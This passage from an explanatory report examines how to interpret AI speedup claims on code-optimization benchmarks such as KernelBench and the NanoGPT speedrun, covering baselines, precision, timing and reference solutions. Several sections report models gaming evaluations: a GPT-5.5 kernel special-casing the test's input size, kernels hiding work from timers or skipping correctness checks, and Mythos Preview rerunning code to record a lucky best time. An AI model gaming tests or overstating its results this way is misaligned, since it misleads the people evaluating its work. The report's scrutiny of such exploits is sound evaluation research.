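Several explanations are possible. Anthropic also made the prompt neutral in the harder version, and a model may stop sooner with less encouragement to push for speed. Code that already looks optimized may have the same effect, because it has no obvious waste to remove. The reference code may also commit the program to a design that is hard to improve further. In the Singularity-Bench side experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol also earned far less when it patched an existing engine than when it wrote a new one, although the existing engine was poor. Finally, the expert's code may be more than four times faster than the original on the fixed processor. A factor of about 4.8 would fully explain Opus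 5's results, but it would still leave Mythos 5 well short of where it finished from the original starter.

Anthropic could separate the effects of the code and the prompt by running each starter with each prompt. At 30 trials per combination, this would take 120 trials per model. Publishing the final running times in seconds would also let readers compare the finished programs directly and compute whatever ratio they need.

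The harder version also shows that a comparison of models can depend on the starter. The two models are practically tied when they start from the original code, but Opus 5 scores 70 percent higher when they start from the reference code. Anthropic gives no margins of error for either result, but that difference is large. Both comparisons are fair because the models received the same code each time, but a tie on one starter doesn't mean that they are equally good at improving code in general. For work at an AI company, the comparison on the optimized code is probably more relevant.

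Weaker and stronger starters suit different purposes. Opus 4 barely reached the expert's level from the original code, so it and every weaker model might have scored close to 1× from the reference code. The original starter separates those early models well and gives a continuous record from Opus 4 to Opus 5, but the reference code is better for separating the strongest models. Anthropic reported results from both for Opus 5. A designer who wants to follow progress over several generations of models should do the same, because replacing the old starter would end the continuous record.

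Anthropic lists a 4× speedup as equivalent to four to eight hours of human effort on both versions of the task. But the harder version starts from the expert solution, which already includes the easier improvements, so making it four times faster again would ordinarily take an expert longer than the first fourfold improvement. Unless someone has timed people on the harder version, the 4× threshold probably understates how many hours a person would need to reach 8.36× or 14.19×.

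### A hiring test with two starting points

Anthropic also changed the starting code of its performance take-home test for job applicants. Applicants get a working program for a simulated processor and try to reduce the clock cycles it needs. The original starter code takes 147,734 cycles. After Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants, Anthropic cut the time limit from four hours to two and supplied starter code that takes 18,532 cycles. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 1,487 cycles.

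That result is a 99× speedup over the original starter (147,734/1,487) and a 12.5× speedup over the later one (18,532/1,487). The two figures differ by a factor of about 8 because Anthropic had made the starting code that much faster. Opus 4.5 started from the later version, so quoting the 99× figure would credit it with improvements that were already in the code it received.

The gain is much smaller when measured against human results on the same test. According to Anthropic, the best applicants reached about 1,790 cycles in two hours, which is 10.4 times faster than the later starter. With their code as the standard, Opus 4.5's 12.5× speedup is the product of a slack of 10.4 and a gain of 1.2. Even this slightly overstates the gain, because Opus 4.5 worked for 11.5 hours in a harness that let it use a lot of computation. After two hours in the same harness, it had reached 1,579 cycles,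 a gain of 1.13.

So one program is 99 times faster than the original starter code, 12.5 times faster than the later version, and 1.2 times faster than the best program people wrote in two hours. The last figure is the most useful for comparing the model with a skilled engineer, and it can't be worked out from a speedup over starter code alone. It only covers two-hour attempts, though, and Anthropic says that people with unlimited time have done substantially better than Opus 4.5.

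The later starter suits a short hiring test because applicants don't spend their two hours on improvements that nearly all of them would find. Including these improvements in the starting code also helps in tests of AI agents. An agent may need only minutes to make them, so the main benefit is that the score becomes easier to interpret.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, has produced a series of starting points with less and less room for improvement. Competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs, and each new record usually builds on the code of the previous one. The first program took 45 minutes, and within about a year the record had fallen below three minutes.

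The early improvements were large. Better learning rates and a different way of representing word positions cut the training time from 45 minutes to 31.4, and the Muon optimizer then cut it to 24.9. Some of the later records saved only a few seconds. If the full 15× speedup had come from about 20 proportionally equal steps, each would have made training about 15 percent faster. An agent that made the 45-minute program 15 percent faster would have done nothing notable, but the same improvement to the three-minute program would have been one of the larger advances of its time.

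*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the competition into a test for agents. In each of its 19 tasks, the agent receives the code of one record and tries to match the next. The agent may also get a hint about what the next record-holder changed, given as pseudocode, a text description or a short paper. The test avoids the problem of unknown slack because the designers know that at least one improvement exists, how much time it saves, and that people who already understood the code found it worthwhile.

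Zhao and colleagues tested models from early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without hints, no agent recovered more than about 20 percent of the human improvement on average. Hints helped, but even the best agents recovered less than half. Since the hints described the improvement, the remaining failures came from trouble turning a known idea into code that made an already fast program faster, not from a lack of ideas. The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym that received a description of the withheld method had similar trouble.

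These models look much weaker here than on a test whose starting code is easy to improve, although they date from about the same time as Opus 4, whose best runs beat the expert on Anthropic's training task. The two results are compatible because an agent can remove a lot of obvious waste from a careless program and still be unable to improve one that specialists have refined for months.

The same percentage can represent a much larger improvement early in the series than late in it. Recovering a fifth of the step from 45 minutes to 31.4 minutes cuts training time by about 163 seconds, or 6 percent. Recovering a fifth of a late step from, say, 180 to 174 seconds cuts it by 1.2 seconds, or 0.7 percent. An average over early and late records gives these results equal weight, although the second could easily be luck.

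Measurement noise is the main drawback of starting from strong code. In an optimization job unrelated to its formal tests, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had run about 160 additional experiments, most of them reruns of identical code in the hope of a lucky time. The model's notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best, a gain of 1.4 percent from chance alone. An error of that size hardly matters on a test where models reach 50×, but it is about as large as some genuine late records in the speedrun. An evaluator that uses strong starter code should therefore run its own timing of the final submission several times and ignore the best time the agent reports. Speedrun entrants must similarly show over repeated runs that their program reliably reaches the target loss.

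Newer models are clearly better at this kind of work, though the public evidence is thin. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR tested it on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the competition. In findings that Anthropic published in the model's system card, METR described the performance as "markedly better" than that of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and as consistent with an above-trend increase in some of the abilities that AI research requires. The findings include no scores and don't describe the starting code, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from slack in that code and how much would have counted as a new record.

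Such results could overstate the models' research ability for two reasons. METR thinks it plausible that the models' training specifically targeted tasks like this one. The speedrun's code is also public, and Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, about a year after Zhao and colleagues published their 19 tasks. A model that remembers a later record can match it without rediscovering anything. If researchers repeated the benchmark with current models, high scores on the old records would be weak evidence of research ability, but improving on the latest record would be strong evidence, because the model would have no published solution to remember.

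Even strong starting code leaves the agent with a precise target and frequent feedback. On Sunlight, a METR task that requires the agent to do open-ended research and write a report, Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level. METR suspects that much of the work at AI companies gives sparser and more expensive feedback than a typical test does. A designer can leave very little room to improve the starting code and still not test whether an agent can choose which experiments are worth running when each one takes a week.

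## Checking a claimed GPU kernel speedup

A claim that an AI system has written a GPU kernel five times faster than PyTorch doesn't show how much room for improvement the PyTorch version had. This is easier to find out for kernels than for most programs, because an evaluator can run a kernel thousands of times in a few minutes and calculate the minimum running time the hardware allows. To check the claim, a reader needs to know what the baseline was, what numerical precision and inputs both programs used, how the evaluator measured time, and how close the new kernel comes to the hardware limit.

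### KernelBench and its score

Many published claims rest on *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 problems, each a short PyTorch program. Level 1 contains 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 contains 100 sequences of operations, which a programmer can often fuse into one kernel so that intermediate results never travel to the GPU's main memory and back. Level 3 contains 50 complete neural networks. The model has to return a program that computes the same result faster, and it can replace any parts of the original with its own kernels. The PyTorch program is both the starter code and the baseline. There is no reference solution, because Ouyang and colleagues expected people to run the benchmark on many kinds of hardware.

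The score is the share of problems on which the kernel is correct and faster than the baseline by more than a chosen factor p:

fast_p = (number of problems with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (number of problems)

KernelBench scores models with fast_p, the share of generated kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the PyTorch baseline. With p = 0, this is the share of correct kernels, and with p = 1, the share that are correct and faster than the baseline. A kernel counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on five random inputs. In early 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of problems on average with one attempt. When a model could revise its kernels after seeing error messages and measurements, the best Level 2 result rose from 36 to 72 percent.

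### Eager PyTorch, torch.compile and tuned libraries

Eager PyTorch is a strong baseline for some operations and a weak one for others. For a matrix multiplication, it calls cuBLAS, a library that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for years. For a chain of simple operations, it starts a separate kernel for each step, and each kernel reads its input from memory and writes its output back. A programmer can remove most of this memory traffic by fusing the steps, but torch.compile does this automatically. A Level 2 speedup over eager PyTorch may therefore be no larger than a user could get by adding one line of code to call torch.compile.

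*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same models against both eager PyTorch and torch.compile. On Level 2, 28.6 percent of GPT-5's kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as eager PyTorch, but only 3.6 percent were at least 1.2 times as fast as torch.compile. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 26.7 to 3.0 percent. When any speedup counted, GPT-5's share fell from 46.7 to 22.1 percent, so most of its kernels that beat torch.compile were less than 1.2 times as fast.

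Part of the reason is that models often replaced a trivial step and left the slow part to PyTorch. In one case, the new kernel accounted for 0.014 percent of the program's GPU time. Even if that kernel took no time, the program would run only about 1.0001 times as fast. Measurement noise can easily push such a program above a speedup threshold of 1, which is a good reason to report a higher threshold as well.

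However, torch.compile is not always the stronger baseline. In the original KernelBench results, the model DeepSeek-R1 beat eager PyTorch on 12 percent of Level 1 problems and torch.compile on 38 percent. Compiled programs have a fixed overhead each time they run, and for a very small kernel this can outweigh the time saved. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, found large differences in both directions. They built robust-kbench, a set of kernel tasks with more varied inputs, and timed the kernels that their own agent system had written on an Nvidia H100 GPU:

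| Kernel | Speedup over eager PyTorch | Speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 12.52× | 0.18× |
| Cross-entropy loss for a small image classifier | 0.91× | 24.87× |
| RMS normalization from a Llama language model | 3.93× | 2.39× |
| Block of a ResNet image model | 2.49× | 2.59× |
| Feed-forward block from a Llama language model | 1.00× | 1.02× |

The layer-normalization kernel, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, appears much faster than the uncompiled baseline but takes more than five times as long as the compiled one. The exact figures are doubtful. They imply that compiling made layer normalization about 70 times faster, which is a lot for an operation that already has its own PyTorch kernel, and the paper's appendix describes the layer-normalization baseline differently. But the kernel also beat the uncompiled baseline and lost to the compiled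 one on two other types of GPU.

A fair comparison uses whichever baseline is faster for each problem. Across the full set of 12 kernels, the geometric mean speedup is 1.97 over eager PyTorch and 2.42 over torch.compile. (In a geometric mean, a kernel that is twice as fast cancels out one that is half as fast.) Against the faster baseline for each problem, the mean is only 1.33. Eight of the 12 kernels are still faster than both baselines, but using either baseline alone would have exaggerated the speedup.

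A compiler also can't fix every inefficient program. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup of 88.63× over torch.compile on a problem that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it only scales each row of the other matrix. With n rows, this takes n multiplications per column instead of n². The agent found this shortcut, which the compiler had missed. Lange and colleagues' system had reached 51× over eager PyTorch on the same problem, but they excluded the problem from their corrected average because the supplied program was inefficient. The speedup is real, but any programmer who knew the matrix was diagonal would probably have written the faster version.

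### Numerical precision

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) is the most thorough re-examination of KernelBench. It tested seven models on Nvidia H200 GPUs, changing the precision at which the PyTorch baseline ran and the inputs used to check the kernels. The mean speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, which means its kernels were somewhat slower than PyTorch. The other six models averaged between 0.47× and 0.80×.

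The precision problem concerns float32, the 32-bit number format that KernelBench programs use, which has about seven significant decimal digits. Since 2020, Nvidia's data center GPUs have also offered a mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs of a matrix multiplication to about three digits. TF32 keeps the range of float32 but uses 10 bits for the fraction instead of 23. The rounding lets the GPU use its Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. Zhang and colleagues say this makes multiplications up to eight times as fast when arithmetic takes most of the time.

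The original KernelBench leaves TF32 off in its baseline, although a PyTorch user can turn it on with a single setting and most neural networks tolerate the loss of accuracy. A model that writes a kernel using the Tensor Cores, or just calls cuBLAS with TF32 enabled, therefore gets credit for a speedup that a user could get by changing the setting. Turning TF32 on made the baseline more than 1.5 times faster on 24 percent of the problems.

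Zhang and colleagues report the separate effects of the TF32 baseline and the stricter correctness tests at each level. On Level 2, the TF32 baseline lowered GPT-5.5's mean from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the stricter tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85×. On Level 1, the stricter tests lowered the mean from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90×. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the baseline accounts for about 95 percent of the fall on Level 2 and about 60 percent on Level 1. Weighted by the number of problems, it accounts for roughly four fifths of the total fall from 1.43× to 0.88×.

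The number of problems affected is more evenly split. With the TF32 baseline alone, at least one of the seven models lost half or more of its speedup on 53 of the 250 problems. The stricter tests alone rejected at least one model's kernel on 29 problems. Both happened on six problems. The stricter tests mattered most on Level 1, which has many simple operations without matrix multiplication that leave more room for shortcuts.

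The corrected figure may be too low. Zhang and colleagues kept the kernels the models had already written and replaced only the baseline's time. In one example, GPT-5.5 passed a matrix multiplication to cuBLAS and fused the four steps that followed it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the PyTorch version took 0.95 milliseconds with TF32, including 0.8 milliseconds for the multiplication, and they report a speedup of 0.21×. GPT-5.5's version must have taken about 4.5 milliseconds. They blame the fused kernel's less efficient use of the GPU, but it would have had to spend about 3.7 milliseconds on steps that originally took 0.15. A more likely explanation is that the cuBLAS call ran in full float32 while the baseline used TF32. They acknowledge that their correction penalizes models that leave the multiplication to cuBLAS, and they consider this intended.

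If so, the original test was unfair to PyTorch and the corrected one was unfair to some of the kernels. Their second experiment avoids both problems because it runs everything in BF16, a 16-bit format that uses the Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5's results in the two comparisons were as follows:

| Level | Speedup over TF32 baseline | Correct | Speedup over BF16 baseline | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
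| 1: single operations | 0.90× | 99.0% | 0.90× | 93.0% |
| 2: sequences | 0.85× | 99.0% | 1.63× | 84.5% |
| 3: complete networks | 0.92× | 96.0% | 1.12× | 82.0% |

Averaged over all the correct kernels, the BF16 speedup is about 1.18×, so GPT-5.5 did beat eager PyTorch at the same precision. The multiplication takes less time in BF16, so the memory traffic that fusion removes is a larger share of the total time. But the baseline is still eager PyTorch, which doesn't fuse operations. Poddar and colleagues measured torch.compile on the Level 2 problems, also on an H200, and found it 1.56 times faster than eager PyTorch. The comparison is rough because they used a different precision, but torch.compile might well achieve most of GPT-5.5's 1.63× speedup.

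In all these results, models tested in May 2026 wrote five separate kernels per problem without running any of them, and Zhang and colleagues kept the fastest correct one. An agent would have timed its kernels and tried something else when one was slower than PyTorch. GPT-5.5 beat the TF32 baseline on 53 percent of the problems, so keeping the PyTorch version for the other 47 percent would have raised its average speedup above 1. The study is therefore weak evidence about what current agents can do, though it is good evidence that the old baseline inflated speedups.

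### Input values and shapes

KernelBench fills most of its test inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1, so a kernel can be correct on the test inputs but wrong on others. For example, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it has no effect on these inputs. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checks whether the input has exactly the test's dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returns it unchanged. This program passed the original test with a recorded speedup of 374×.

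For inputs of any other size, the same program runs a correct ReLU kernel, so testing it on several sizes would not have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the size and changed the values. They multiplied the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and rejected any kernel that failed on any version. The ReLU program and most of the other rejected kernels failed on negative inputs. Tests with larger and smaller inputs revealed honest mistakes, such as a variance formula that loses most of its accuracy by subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

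Some errors still passed the new tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine the 453 kernels that passed and beat the TF32 baseline. Both flagged the same six, and manual review confirmed four as exploits. One kernel, written by the model Kimi K2.6, computes an average over about a billion numbers but pairs many of them with the wrong labels. Because the labels are random, the wrong pairing barely changes the average, and rescaling the inputs would not reveal the error. It would show up in a test whose labels follow a pattern.

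Another of the four shows that input values can affect a kernel's speed as well as its correctness. GPT-5.5 had to compute running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. When all the numbers are below 1, the product soon becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The kernel stops there and leaves the rest of the row at zero, which made it 4.3 times faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues count this as an exploit, but the kernel's answers are right for all ordinary finite inputs, since zero times any of them is zero. The speedup doesn't carry over to rows whose product stays well above zero, because the kernel can't stop early on them. An evaluator should therefore time a kernel on realistic data as well as check its answers on unusual data.

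Stricter tests can't help when a task has a trivial answer. Three of the Level 2 problems produce zeros for every input. GPT-5.5 found this and returned zeros directly, with speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. The answers are correct, so Zhang and colleagues removed the problems from the benchmark.

A stricter correctness test can raise the mean speedup. Tightening the allowed error from 0.001 to 0.0001 on the same kernels lowered GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 kernels from 99 to 83 percent, but raised its mean speedup from 0.90× to 1.25×. The mean covers only correct kernels, and the stricter limit excluded many slow ones whose results differed slightly because they added numbers in a different order. A mean speedup is therefore hard to interpret without the share of correct kernels.

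Researchers disagree about whether a kernel should also have to work for other shapes. Zhang and colleagues think not, because a kernel for a known size can be faster for legitimate reasons. One of GPT-5.5's kernels, which assumes exactly 64 channels, is 2.2 times faster than PyTorch partly because the compiler can lay out all 64 steps in advance. Lange and colleagues tested their kernels on new shapes. The layer-normalization kernel and one for a small linear layer lost performance, while the ResNet kernel kept its advantage. The appropriate test depends on the claim. A company that always runs one model with one input size can use a specialized kernel, but a kernel meant to replace a library function has to be fast for the sizes the library's users work with.

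### Measuring time

The main processor moves on while the GPU is still working, so a carelessly placed timer can stop before the GPU has finished. A program's first runs are also often slower than later ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore made three warm-up runs and averaged ten timed ones, using timers on the GPU itself. Lange and colleagues made 25 warm-up runs and 2,000 timed ones, which gives a more reliable result for a kernel that takes only a few microseconds. Starting a very short kernel can also take the main processor longer than the kernel takes to run, and the speedup then mostly measures how the program launches its work.

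Noise matters most when the claimed gain is small. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) cites a reexamination of four code optimization benchmarks. When each program was timed 30 times, only 6.11 percent of the implementations labeled as fast were significantly faster than the standard version. HPCAgent-Bench itself has 722 kernels from scientific computing, machine learning and tests of compilers. It counts a speedup only if it passes a statistical test, and otherwise records a speedup of 1. The test is lenient. A submission exactly as fast as the baseline still has about a one in ten chance of getting credit for a speedup on a given input, though the credited speedup is usually small.

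Budanaz and colleagues also have a separate program time the submission, so the agent cannot report its own time. The program uses inputs that the agent has never seen, with sizes and values drawn from a secret random seed. The agent can request practice scores, but these use a different seed, so it cannot store answers to the final test in advance.

Timing a kernel repeatedly measures its speed but doesn't predict how fast the same agent's next kernel will be. Budanaz and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.8-27B 20 times on one kernel and got speedups from 0.51× to 100×, because the agent chose different algorithms in different runs. Results varied little on a machine learning kernel called gelu. They attribute this to the PyTorch baseline, which already used the processor's cores in parallel, so the agent could only fine-tune the code. A single large speedup over a weak baseline may therefore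 depend heavily on one lucky choice of algorithm.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to time the kernel alone or the whole program. In one KernelOPT run, a kernel was 30.75 times faster than its predecessor in isolation, but the program containing it ran at 0.994 times the baseline's speed. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of the original running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program should speed up by

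1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a kernel takes up a fraction f = 0.1 of a program's original run time, even an infinitely fast replacement makes the program only 1.11 times faster. Poddar and colleagues had reports on individual kernels for 126 problems. On 37 of them, at least one kernel was more than 3 percent faster in isolation, but the complete program was no faster or was slower. They don't know how much of this came from small values of f and how much from extra work such as converting data between layouts. Users care about the complete program, so its run time is the one to report.

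### The hardware limit

A GPU can move only so many bytes and do only so many calculations per second. A kernel's running time therefore can't be shorter than either of two quantities:

- the bytes it must read and write, divided by the memory bandwidth
- the calculations it must do, divided by the GPU's peak rate at that precision

A reviewer could have rejected the ReLU claim with this check alone, without reading any code. The input has about 1.61 billion four-byte numbers, or 6.4 gigabytes. A ReLU kernel that produces a new array has to read all of them and write as many back, moving 12.9 gigabytes in total. An H200 can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so the operation takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a kernel that does all this work to be 374 times faster than PyTorch, PyTorch would have had to take at least a second, which is implausible for such a simple operation.

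The same calculation shows how much improvement is still possible. If PyTorch's version already runs at 80 percent of the limit, no kernel that does the same work at the same precision can be more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times faster. Similarly, when a kernel uses more than 80 percent of the available memory or computing speed, KernelOPT recommends adjusting the kernel's settings and doesn't look for a new design.

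The hardware limit rises when a kernel uses lower precision, because the GPU can then do more calculations per second. It also changes when a kernel uses a method that needs fewer operations. The diagonal matrix problem, for example, can be solved with far fewer operations than the supplied program uses. A kernel that appears to exceed the limit has therefore done less work than the reviewer assumed, used lower precision, or made the timer record too short a time. Only doing less work can be a legitimate speedup over a full-precision baseline.

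### Corrected claims

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, claiming speedups of 10 to 100 times on common PyTorch operations. Outside users soon found that some of its kernels were much slower than claimed, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

The other result was for CUDA-L1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. The first version of its paper, from July 2025, reported an average speedup of 17.7× on KernelBench, and a later version gives 3.12×. The later version describes a timing trick. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time, but the timer measured only the main one. Some kernels moved their work to other streams, so the timer stopped before that work was finished.

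Lange and colleagues, who include members of Sakana's original team, later measured how much flawed problems had contributed to results like theirs. Their newer system averaged a 3.13× speedup over eager PyTorch on the 200 problems of Levels 1 and 2. After they removed the problems they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49×. One excluded kernel had reached 123.6× on a problem that applies softmax to a list with only one number. Softmax scales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, so the result here is always 1 and the kernel can skip every earlier step.

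The 1.49× figure may be too low. Lange and colleagues removed more than 80 of the 200 problems, most of them because Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the supplied program as inefficient. Some of the removed problems look like ordinary sequences of operations that a good kernel would fuse, such as a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU. A speedup on such a problem reflects real, if routine, skill. A fair average for their system probably lies between the two figures. A torch.compile baseline would have been a less subjective way to discount routine fusion.

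Their filter followed METR's February 2025 study of automated kernel engineering. According to Lange and colleagues, METR had found about 40 of KernelBench's problems flawed, for example because the baseline was inefficient, the outputs were so close to zero that a wrong answer could pass, or the outputs hardly changed with the input. A test that keeps such problems can exaggerate what a model's kernels achieve. Zhang and colleagues credit the same study with showing that a model does better when it can make many attempts and use more computation, so a test that allows only one attempt with little computation understates what the model could do.

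### Gains over strong baselines

KernelOPT provides the most detailed recent results for an agent measured against torch.compile. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, finds the slow kernels in the compiler's output, rewrites and times them over several rounds, and then times the complete program. Poddar and colleagues ran it on all 250 KernelBench problems, with the compiler set to search more widely than usual for fast kernels:

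| Level | Mean speedup over eager PyTorch | Mean speedup over torch.compile | The same, with precision-related gains counted as 1× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single operations | 1.72× | 1.40× | 1.14× |
| 2: sequences | 1.79× | 1.15× | 1.07× |
| 3: complete networks | 1.56× | 1.07× | 1.04× |

The last column leaves out 17 problems on which the new program used, or may have used, a lower precision. Those problems accounted for 57 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Without them, the overall mean speedup over torch.compile falls from 1.23× to about 1.09×, and the diagonal matrix problem accounts for about a fifth of the remaining gain. The median speedup over torch.compile was 1.01× on Level 1 and 1.00× on the other two levels.

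These averages are not comparable with GPT-5.5's 0.88×. When KernelOPT failed to improve a program, Poddar and colleagues kept the compiled version and counted a speedup of 1×, so failures couldn't pull the average below 1×. This rule is sensible for a tool, since a user would also keep the compiled version, but it means that an average slightly above 1× is compatible with failure on most problems.

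Even so, some of the gains are real. KernelOPT beat torch.compile by more than 3 percent on 70 problems, or 53 without the precision-related ones. One kernel was 11.38 times faster on a convolution that treats each channel separately and uses an asymmetric filter, an unusual operation that compiler and library developers have less reason to optimize. Lange and colleagues' RMS normalization kernel was 2.39 times faster than torch.compile and beat both baselines on all three types of GPU they tried. Agents seem to do best on operations that move a lot of data for little arithmetic, and on unusual operations that library authors have neglected. They have gained much less on large matrix multiplications at equal precision and on complete networks.

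Zhang and colleagues' favorite example of a genuine gain depends on the baseline more than they suggest. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, that was 8.5 times faster than eager PyTorch. The gain is plausible, since the supplied PyTorch program runs seven kernels that each read and write the whole array, while the new kernel makes a single pass. But PyTorch has a built-in GELU function that also works in one pass, and the supplied program doesn't use it. Lange and colleagues had excluded this problem because its baseline was inefficient. The new kernel is correct and fast, but it probably improves little on what PyTorch users already have.

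*The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports larger speedups over torch.compile, from 2.08× to 20.77× on Level 3 problems. The measurements were fairly careful, with 32 warm-up runs, 128 timed runs and a stricter limit on numerical error than before. Li, Wu and colleagues also reran the published kernels of the AI CUDA Engineer and CUDA-L1 on the same type of GPU and found their own faster. But they chose a subset of the 50 networks, so their range is a poor guide to the typical speedup. KernelOPT's mean of 1.07× covers all 50, and its best Level 3 result was 4.12×. The two studies used different GPUs and compiler settings, so the difference in their results doesn't prove that either is wrong.

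HPCAgent-Bench compares agents with another strong baseline, automatic parallelizers, which rewrite ordinary loops to use many processor cores. The agents' programs were up to 5.0 times faster. Budanaz and colleagues then moved these programs to another machine, where 93 to 99 percent of those without hardware-specific code still gave correct results. The kernels that gained most on the first machine also tended to gain most on the second, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84, so the gains evidently don't come only from fitting the code to one computer. The benchmark's GPU results need more caution because it divides the time of a CPU baseline by the time of the GPU program, so a large part of the speedup may come from the GPU itself.

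KernelOPT and HPCAgent-Bench did not use the strongest models of late 2026, so their results probably understate what the best agents can now do. Claude Opus 5.5's inference engine beat SGLang in Singularity-Bench, and faster kernels raised the engine's income by 12 percent during development. This gain was for a complete system on one fixed job, and it is much closer to the KernelOPT averages than to the speedup multiples claimed in most announcements.

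Even widely used code can sometimes be made much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that no one wrote a fast kernel for its attention step for five years. That kernel, FlashAttention, was two to four times faster than the standard version. An agent that found an improvement like this would save a company far more than an agent that beat a careless baseline by a factor of 50. Small gains can also be worth more than the compute used to find them. KernelOPT used about 15 GPU-hours per network on Level 3, where its mean gain at unchanged precision was 4 percent. For a company that runs one such network on 10,000 GPUs, that gain would free nearly 400 of them.

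## Choosing and validating a reference solution

KernelBench has no reference solution, so its scores show whether a kernel beats PyTorch but not how it compares with a specialist's kernel. A designer who wants that comparison has to choose whose kernel will mark the top of the scale, then check that it runs faster than the original code on the test machines.

### What can serve as a reference

Tasks built on a repository usually use an expert's patch (a set of changes to existing code) as the reference solution. An agent that matches it has done work that the project's maintainers considered worth accepting. Public projects supply thousands of such patches for free, but they seldom record how long the work took, and a model may have seen the patch in training. The expert also had to write readable code that works well for users with other inputs, whereas a test usually scores the agent on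 one workload. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which an expert made a plotting library's rotation function 1.9 times faster by avoiding slow array operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made it 2.4 times faster by storing the last rotation matrix, which helps only programs that rotate by the same angle again.

When the reference solution is a published method, like the ones ResearchGym withholds, an agent can show that it can match a research paper's result, but some of those results are easy to match. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to write a reasonable baseline for each of 36 prediction tasks. The tasks came from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep learning method. The baselines had to run within 30 minutes, without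 a graphics processor or pretrained models. On a scale where 0 is a trivial prediction, such as always guessing the average, and 1 is the published method, the median baseline scored 0.955. The baselines matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks.

Individual results may be inaccurate because most task descriptions included the published score and Ellington and colleagues could not reconstruct every task exactly. But a designer can run the same check in an afternoon before adopting a published method as a reference. If half an hour of routine modeling reaches the published score, matching that score is poor evidence of research ability.

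Production systems, such as the human-built ones in Singularity-Bench, set a more practical standard, because an agent that matches one has built something good enough for real use, at least on the job tested. The designer has to choose a version and configure it properly for that job. As developers keep improving the system, the chosen version gradually falls behind the one people use. The code is also often public.

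The best entry in a competition is often the strongest human reference, since many people have tried to beat it under the same rules. But it can become outdated quickly. For example, an early NanoGPT speedrun record would be far too easy a target today. A winning entry may also depend on the contest's hardware, so a program tuned for eight GPUs could be a poor reference for an agent that has only one.

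A theoretical optimum can serve as the reference without an expert having to write a solution. Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) has 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. For each problem, it calculates the shortest running time the hardware allows and measures how much of the gap between a baseline and that limit a new kernel closes. The limit stays the same when software improves, and a model can't memorize a program that reaches it if none exists. But because the limit may be unreachable, a score is hard to interpret on its own. Closing 70 percent of the gap could be routine work or better than any engineer has managed.

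The limit also depends on assumptions other than numerical precision. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) explains that a calculation can set an unreachable limit if it ignores how data has to fit into the GPU's on-chip memory. Many research tasks have no such calculation, because nobody can work out the lowest validation loss that a given training budget allows.

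### Three benchmarks built on expert patches

GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency test whether agents can speed up public software projects, mostly Python libraries for science and data analysis, without breaking them. Each task starts from the code as it was just before an expert made it faster, and the expert's patch is the reference solution.

For *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find promising patches in the histories of 10 codebases and to write performance tests for them. After a manual review, they kept 102 tasks. The median patch changes 108 lines. An agent succeeds if its code is correct and runs at least 95 percent as fast as the expert's code. It gets no partial credit for a smaller speedup.

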